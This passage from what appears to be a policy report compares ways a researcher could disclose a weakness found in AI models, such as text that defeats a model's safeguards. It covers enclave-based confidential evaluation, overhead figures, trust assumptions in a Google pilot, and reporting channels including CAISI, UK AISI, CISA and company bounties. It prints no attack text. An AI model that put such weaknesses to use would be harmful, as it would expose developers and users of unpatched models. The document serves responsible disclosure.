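|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | Nvidia H100, as in the pilot | 4–8% less work done in a given time |
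| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | Nvidia H100 | Responses take about 21–30% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | Nvidia B200, a newer model | 1–3% less work with careful set-up, or 30–40% with standard software |

An evaluator who can leave a test running overnight could tolerate even the highest of these figures. People's time is the bigger constraint. Trask, Messing and colleagues identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and a company would have to repeat much of that work with each new evaluator.

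The pilot also required more trust in Google than the term "double-blind" suggests. An enclave is secure only if the company that runs the computers does not collude with the chip's manufacturer. Google owned the model, ran the cloud computer and provided the services that signed and checked the attestation. Users must also trust whoever hosts the machine not to attack the chip physically, as *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains for a similar type of enclave. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes a defence. Using another company's cloud would have been safer for AVERI, but Google would have had to put its weights on a competitor's machine.

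AVERI accepted a second compromise. Google found it too difficult to run Gemini using only open-source components, so nobody outside the company could inspect all the code or check it against the list of approved operations. An unapproved operation could in theory have copied the questions, which the procedure was supposed to make impossible. There is no sign that this happened.

Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single processor, but the largest models need many. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between processors could reveal secrets about a model. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought the technique needed to become significantly more efficient before it could work for frontier models. The August pilot has not resolved that concern.

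An enclave would help the researcher with only part of the problem. Suppose a fifth company is about to release a model. If the company agreed, the researcher could use an enclave to test whether the text defeats the model without showing the company the text. But if the attack worked, the researcher would still have to hand the text over, because engineers cannot easily repair a weakness they cannot see.

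### Who hears about the weakness

The researcher's choice of channel largely determines who gets the warning.

| Channel | Whom the researcher can tell | Who learns, and how soon | Who may never learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | CAISI, as an outsider to the agreements | CAISI at once, and developers whenever it tells them | Developers without agreements, and the public |
| UK AISI | AISI, also as an outsider | AISI at once, then developers and perhaps the public, with no deadline | Developers it does not work with, unless it publishes |
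| FMF exchange | Nobody directly, though a member company can pass the warning on | The six members, if the first one shares it, with no deadline | SpaceXAI, start-ups, Chinese developers and the public |
| Attack datasets | Everyone through an open collection, or the organisers of a closed one | Everyone on publication, including attackers, or selected companies after a competition | With a closed collection, everyone outside it |
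| Public research computing | Nobody in particular, as it has no warning channel | Readers of the published results, probably months later | Developers who miss the paper |
| Evaluators and academics | Each company, through its bounty or reporting address | The companies that the researcher contacts, the same day | Any company that the researcher did not test or may not tell |
| Incident reports | California, through its channel for the public | Possibly nobody, since officials need not read it | Probably the other companies and the public |

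The fastest way to report the weakness is to write to all four companies on the same day. The researcher would have to deal with four sets of rules, and any company that has not promised a safe harbour might close the researcher's account. None of the four would have to tell any other company about the weakness. They would not have to report it to California either, because it has not yet hurt anyone.

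The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) comes closer to offering a single place to send reports. Anyone can email a report to its cyber defence collaborative, which can check it, remove identifying details and pass it to companies and foreign partners. But CISA designed this process for security problems, so it suits a report about the stolen files much better than one about the pathogen. The coordination centre that Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed in 2025 would handle both.

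People who run open-weight models are the hardest to reach. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every customer at once, but a developer that has released its weights cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. Many of those users will hear of the weakness only when the researcher publishes it, at the same time as attackers. If the researcher waits 30 business days, normally the longest delay a company can impose under the EU Code, the four companies get about six weeks to make repairs, while anyone running a vulnerable open-weight model remains exposed without knowing it.
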